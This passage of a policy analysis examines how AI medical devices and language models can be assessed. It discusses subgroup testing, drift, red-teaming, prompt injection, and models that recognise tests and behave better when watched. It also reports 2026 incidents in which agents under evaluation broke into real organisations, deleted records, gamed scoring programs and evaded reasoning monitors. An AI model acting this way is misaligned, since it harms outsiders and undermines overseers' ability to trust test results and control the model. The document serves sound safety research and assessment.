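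Subgroup analysis measures this directly. The manufacturer collects X-rays from patients whose diagnosis doctors have confirmed, and calculates the detection rate separately for each group. Suppose the software finds 93 per cent of cancers in a group that makes up nine tenths of the cancer patients, and 80 per cent in the remaining tenth. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.917,

which looks fine and would pass a threshold of 90 per cent. The smaller group also has to be large enough in the test. With 100 cancer patients from that group, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 80 per cent runs from about 72 to 88 per cent.

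To detect and correct bias, the manufacturer may need data on patients' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The EU allows manufacturers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose if other data would not work and they delete the sensitive data afterwards.

#### Drift after deployment

A device can become less accurate after release because its surroundings change, a problem known as drift. A hospital might buy scanners that produce sharper images than those in the training data. A test before release cannot measure the effect of scanners that the hospital does not have yet.

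The AI Act requires manufacturers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. For the X-ray software, this could mean comparing its results with diagnoses confirmed later. If a group of hospitals confirms 200 lung cancers each quarter and the software's detection rate falls from 92 to 85 per cent, it misses 30 cancers a quarter instead of 16. Confirmation can take months, so the manufacturer should also watch for earlier signs, such as a sudden change in the share of X-rays with high scores. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template.

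#### Over-reliance

The radiologist is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but may stop looking carefully after months of good results. The Act's article on human oversight mentions this tendency, known as automation bias. Attacking the software shows how it fails, but not whether a tired radiologist would notice the failure.

In a reader study, radiologists interpret the same X-rays with and without the software, including some cases where its result is wrong. If they find 85 per cent of the cancers the software misses when working alone, but only 65 per cent after seeing its false all-clear, the software has made them worse at catching the errors the hospital relies on them to catch. Since 2026, the AI Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions have also covered medical devices, so a manufacturer may be able to study this in a working hospital before selling the device, subject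 to other laws on such tests.

Mistakes can also pass from the clinician to the software. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested how flawed advice affects a model, using 259 poor suggestions for the next step in a patient's care that a medical student drafted and a clinician reviewed. Red-teaming can show whether a model goes along with a doctor's mistake, but assessors still need a reader study to find out what the doctor does next.

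### Whether the law should require red-teaming

The main argument for requiring red-teaming is that other tests miss too much. The systematic review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* found red-teaming in seven of its studies and describes it as particularly valuable for discovering new kinds of failure. A manufacturer whose model has good exam scores has little commercial reason to pay people to look for its failures. Chang and colleagues say that people who work in medicine should evaluate these models, not only the companies that build them. Article 55 also provides a precedent, and it would be odd to require adversarial testing of a general-purpose model but not of a diagnostic device built on it.

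A legal duty to red-team needs a definition of red-teaming, and Feffer and colleagues found none that researchers agreed on. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes most medical red-teaming as fragmented, confined to single fields or based on a small number of prompts. If the law required "red-teaming" without defining it, a manufacturer could run 50 old prompts, find no problems and present the result as proof of safety.

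Another objection to compulsory red-teaming is its cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly postponed the problem. The argument concerns the duties in general, but it has some force here because a small manufacturer might pay for red-teaming by cutting its subgroup analysis. That would probably be a bad trade for a device that only scores images inside a closed hospital network, but less so for a chatbot that advises patients directly, since anyone could try to manipulate it.

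The case for requiring adversarial testing is stronger than the case for requiring something called red-teaming. Article 15 already makes manufacturers responsible for protecting their devices against particular attacks. A standard could require them to test devices against those attacks wherever they are plausible, with methods adapted to the device, and to report the details that the FDA recommends for penetration tests. An assessor could then reject a test that was too short, or whose testers had never worked with medical images, even if it found no failures.

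## Why learned components are hard to assess by either method

An assessor could examine the log-ins and network connections of the X-ray software much as Microsoft's teams examined ordinary products in 1999. The learned components are harder to assess because they have properties that ordinary software mostly lacks. There are six of these properties. A language model that acts on a user's behalf may have all six, but a network that only scores images does not, because it takes no written instructions and cannot plan around a test.

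### No specification of the right output

Testers have to know what a system should do before they can say it has failed. They can compare the bank's payslip page with the rule that customers see only their own payslips. Developers often train a component because nobody can write such a rule, for example one stating which patterns of grey in an X-ray mean cancer. The developers have examples with known answers, but nothing that gives the right output for every new input. In Singapore, annotators couldn't agree on whether a model showed bias when it suggested cities in Bihar to a man from Bihar.

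Written criteria help, but they only approximate the quality of an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, includes results from HealthBench Professional, which marks answers for clinicians against set criteria. A long answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7, but neither score is the share of answers that were medically right.

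However, people can recognise many failures without a complete specification. Showing a payslip to a stranger is clearly wrong, and a later diagnosis can settle whether the software missed a cancer. Developers can also state more rules than they do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra took malicious actions against simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when AISI did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled it out more explicitly. But nobody can list every forbidden action in advance, and clearer instructions do not help when people disagree about the right answer.

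### One process in the diagram

An analyst using STRIDE divides a system into parts small enough to examine. If "deliver the newspaper" is too vague, the analyst can split it into a log-in check, a database query and a program that builds the page. A trained model is a single process in the diagram, and the analyst applies the same six checks to it whether it contains a thousand adjusted numbers or a trillion. Splitting it into its layers would not help much, because nobody assigned each layer a separate job. So Mauri and Damiani could find the step at which someone might flip the solar farm's training labels, but not the readings that the trained model would misjudge.

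Red-teamers have a similar problem when they try to trace a failure to its cause. Microsoft's team traced the flaw in the video service to an outdated copy of FFmpeg, which the developers replaced. Anthropic found it much harder to explain why some of its Claude models attacked real companies during tests in 2026. It reran the models from various points in the records with altered evidence, examined their internal activity and searched training data going back to the Claude 4 series, but found no single root cause for the biased reasoning that preceded the worst attack.

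Better tools for interpreting models may reduce this difficulty, although existing ones had mixed results on planted flaws. An assessor also does not need to understand the whole model to detect one dangerous tendency. A language model's written reasoning partly shows how it reached an answer, but it may be getting less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

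### Instructions and data in one channel

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older software flaw in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model has no equivalent separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an NCSC expert as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", where a token is a word or word fragment. An analyst can draw a trust boundary around the bank's assistant, but not between the bank's instructions and an applicant's bank statement once the model has received both.

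Developers can train models to ignore instructions in outside material, and this has made attacks much less likely to succeed. In OpenAI's own tests, resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent with Astra. On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan collected, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

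These are large improvements, but the Gray Swan attacks came from contests earlier in the year, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. OpenAI had also trained Astra with the same kind of automated attacker that it used in its own test. And even a low failure rate matters to a firm that receives a lot of hostile e-mail. If each attack independently had a 0.21 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 would succeed is

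1 − 0.9979^1000 ≈ 0.88.

The NCSC argues that such defences are attempts to separate instructions from data in a technology that does not distinguish between them. Training can lower the failure rate, but it does not give the analyst a boundary to rely on.

### No agreed measure of coverage

Testers of ordinary software can measure how much of a program their tests executed. If the tests executed 85 per cent of its lines, the testers know to look next at the other 15 per cent, although the executed lines may still contain errors. This measure is almost useless for a typical image classifier, because the same code processes every image, and processing a single image may execute nearly all of it. Testers could instead count how many of the network's units respond to at least one test image, but a set of images might activate every unit and still not include one that the model misclassifies.

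Running more tests does not make up for gaps in what they cover. Rehberger tried 100,000 random images without fooling his husky classifier, but later succeeded with another image. Anthropic discovered a gap in its own testing only after its models had attacked real companies. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no solution within the permitted scope. It could have run thousands more of its usual exercises without noticing the omission.

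One answer is to sample from real use. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, had Astra redo the last part of each, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitoring program flagged 34 serious actions for Astra, such as disabling a monitoring system or uploading sensitive data without approval, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks came from recent work at OpenAI, these counts have a clear denominator, which most red-team exercises lack.

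It does not cover attackers, who deliberately look for unusual inputs, or uses that nobody has tried yet. Outside assessors will also find it hard to copy because companies usually cannot share users' private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a separate post. The most informative evidence is therefore often available only to the companies that built the models.

### Findings that expire with the next version

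A programmer who repairs a payslip page can see which lines have changed and retest whatever depends on them. Retraining a model adjusts numbers that contribute to many unrelated answers, so fixing one behaviour can alter another. Astra received fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, including for deception, but more for searching for log-in credentials. Anthropic reported similarly mixed results for Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted misuse better than its predecessor but was slightly more susceptible to harmful standing instructions and more often discouraging towards users.

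Ordinary software also breaks in unexpected places after an update, so developers rerun their old tests. OpenAI does the same with known jailbreaks and adds new rounds of automated attacks. The new rounds matter because old attacks make a new model look good. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from programs instructed to beat earlier models, so those models can be expected to do worse on it.

A manufacturer can also keep using the version it tested. This is practical for the X-ray scoring network, which the manufacturer controls. It is harder for the language model that drafts the reports, because the supplier may withdraw the old version.

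Assessors' assumptions can also become outdated. AISI's *Incident Report* concerns a test in July 2026 in which the institute let AI agents use the open internet, partly so that they could download tools. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model whether each record came from a test. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.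 The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The real-use records also came from public sources, and may differ from a company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues found that 11.25 per cent of the variation in the models' ratings of such records depended on which model had produced the record, although this should have made no difference.

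Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, checked Astra's written reasoning for unprompted mentions of being tested. According to OpenAI's report, these appeared in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. The rate was only 9.6 per cent in OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks, so it depends heavily on the test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend.

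Other developers' models show similar tendencies. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as much as US models. Anthropic's measure for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses the model's internal activity. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, in 43 per cent of audit records a judge linked test recognition to a particular choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. However, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

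*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, done in a couple of days, that added a line telling the model that its task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. If Fable 5.2 recognises a test, it could therefore look much more honest than it is.

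Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model's guess about what the testers want may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

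A model's ability to recognise tests would be harmless if it behaved the same way regardless, so the most direct response is to measure how its behaviour differs between tests and real use. OpenAI has begun to track this difference. But a new model has no record of real use before release, so developers have to extrapolate from older models or simulations.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Red-teamers usually treat the model as the target of an attack or as a tool that an attacker might misuse. In the summer of 2026, several developers and testers disclosed that models under evaluation had themselves attacked outsiders.

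In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept cheats. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and one model deleted a real company's records.

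In 10 of 122 runs at AISI, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had not expected agents to use their internet access against real people, and the testers' threat models had left this out. AISI noticed the activity through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal a risk of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's, and reported its best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection.

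A STRIDE analysis could have included the threat, because a diagram of AISI's test would show a data flow from the agent to the internet, and an analyst could ask what the agent might tamper with at the other end. But AISI had ruled the threat out by assumption in its earlier judgement about internet access, as the analysts in Van Landuyt and Joosen's study often did with threats. There had also been a warning on 22 July, three days before the unsanctioned activity began, when *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported AISI's finding that all five models in another study had taken forbidden shortcuts in hacking tests, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs.

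The incidents do not show how often models would do this in ordinary use. The testers had switched off filters that normally block hacking, and most of AISI's 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The models' own explanations are also hard to interpret. Anthropic at first said that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the simulation. Anthropic later called this explanation too strong, because making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the targets were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

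Anthropic has since recreated that incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after generating text that correctly identified the environment as simulated, so the 30 per cent rate may not apply to real systems. In a later report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

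### Treating the model as untrusted

Assessors can avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that the model may produce any output, including the one an attacker would most like, and examining what the rest of the system would let that output do. The NCSC recommends something close to this for prompt injection. It compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its own powers. According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC wants organisations to control which internal systems an AI component can reach and which actions it can trigger.

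At the loan bank, the assistant could run under a log-in that opens only the current applicant's file. It then could not retrieve another customer's payslips, even if the model followed hidden text in a bank statement telling it to. The bank could also require a person to approve every loan, and log each file the assistant opens. STRIDE is well suited to finding where such controls are missing, because it treats the model as another untrusted party outside a trust boundary. The analyst does not have to understand how the model works internally or test every input, and the controls remain in place when the supplier retrains it. This approach would also catch excessive permissions, which all three methods missed on the e-mail system.

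The controls have to be outside the model. OpenAI gave its models a written policy on when to ask for a user's approval, and tested them on office tasks designed to cause mistakes. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent and Astra's from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent, though Astra's rate of leaking data stayed about the same. The policy helped, but it only works when the model follows it, whereas a payment system can reject every transfer that lacks the user's approval, whatever the model does. AISI likewise concluded that containment should not depend on the model refraining from testing its boundaries.

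Outside controls can fail too, as Anthropic's misconfigured test environments did. The company believes proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but still wants models that behave well when isolation fails. Monitoring is a weaker control than isolation. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Even a monitor that works may detect a problem too late. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), the NCSC's technology chief warns against relying on detection after an incident.

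Limiting a model's powers does not help when the harm comes from the output it is supposed to give. In the NCSC's example of the CV with hidden text, the recruiter's model needs no special permissions to recommend the candidate, and a log would record an ordinary recommendation. The bank's screening model could refuse creditworthy applicants from one district without crossing any trust boundary, because it is meant to refuse some applicants. The X-ray software can miss a tumour even when every access control works.

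The bank could use the model only for advice and let a loan officer decide, but the officer may come to accept its advice without much thought. Assessors therefore still need evidence about the outputs from red-teaming, subgroup analysis and studies of the people who use them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC's expert says that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

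### What better tools could change

The main obstacle to retesting each new version is cost, which automated attacks are already reducing. Explaining a model's inner workings is harder, but no known principle rules it out for ordinary flaws. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues about undetectable backdoors does not cover such flaws.

Current language models work in a way that leaves no boundary between instructions and data. More training will not create one, though a different design might. A better measure of coverage could show testers what they have neglected, but it could not prove that no failures remain, just as counting executed lines cannot prove this for ordinary software.

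People first have to decide what makes a loan decision fair, or whether the suggestion about Bihar was biased, because no tool can settle that for them. Testers can then measure how often a model departs from those judgements.

Test recognition is the hardest of the six to classify. Developers can make tests more realistic, but newer models are getting better at recognising tests. To check that a test is realistic enough, developers would need to know how the model behaves in real use, which is what the test is supposed to predict.
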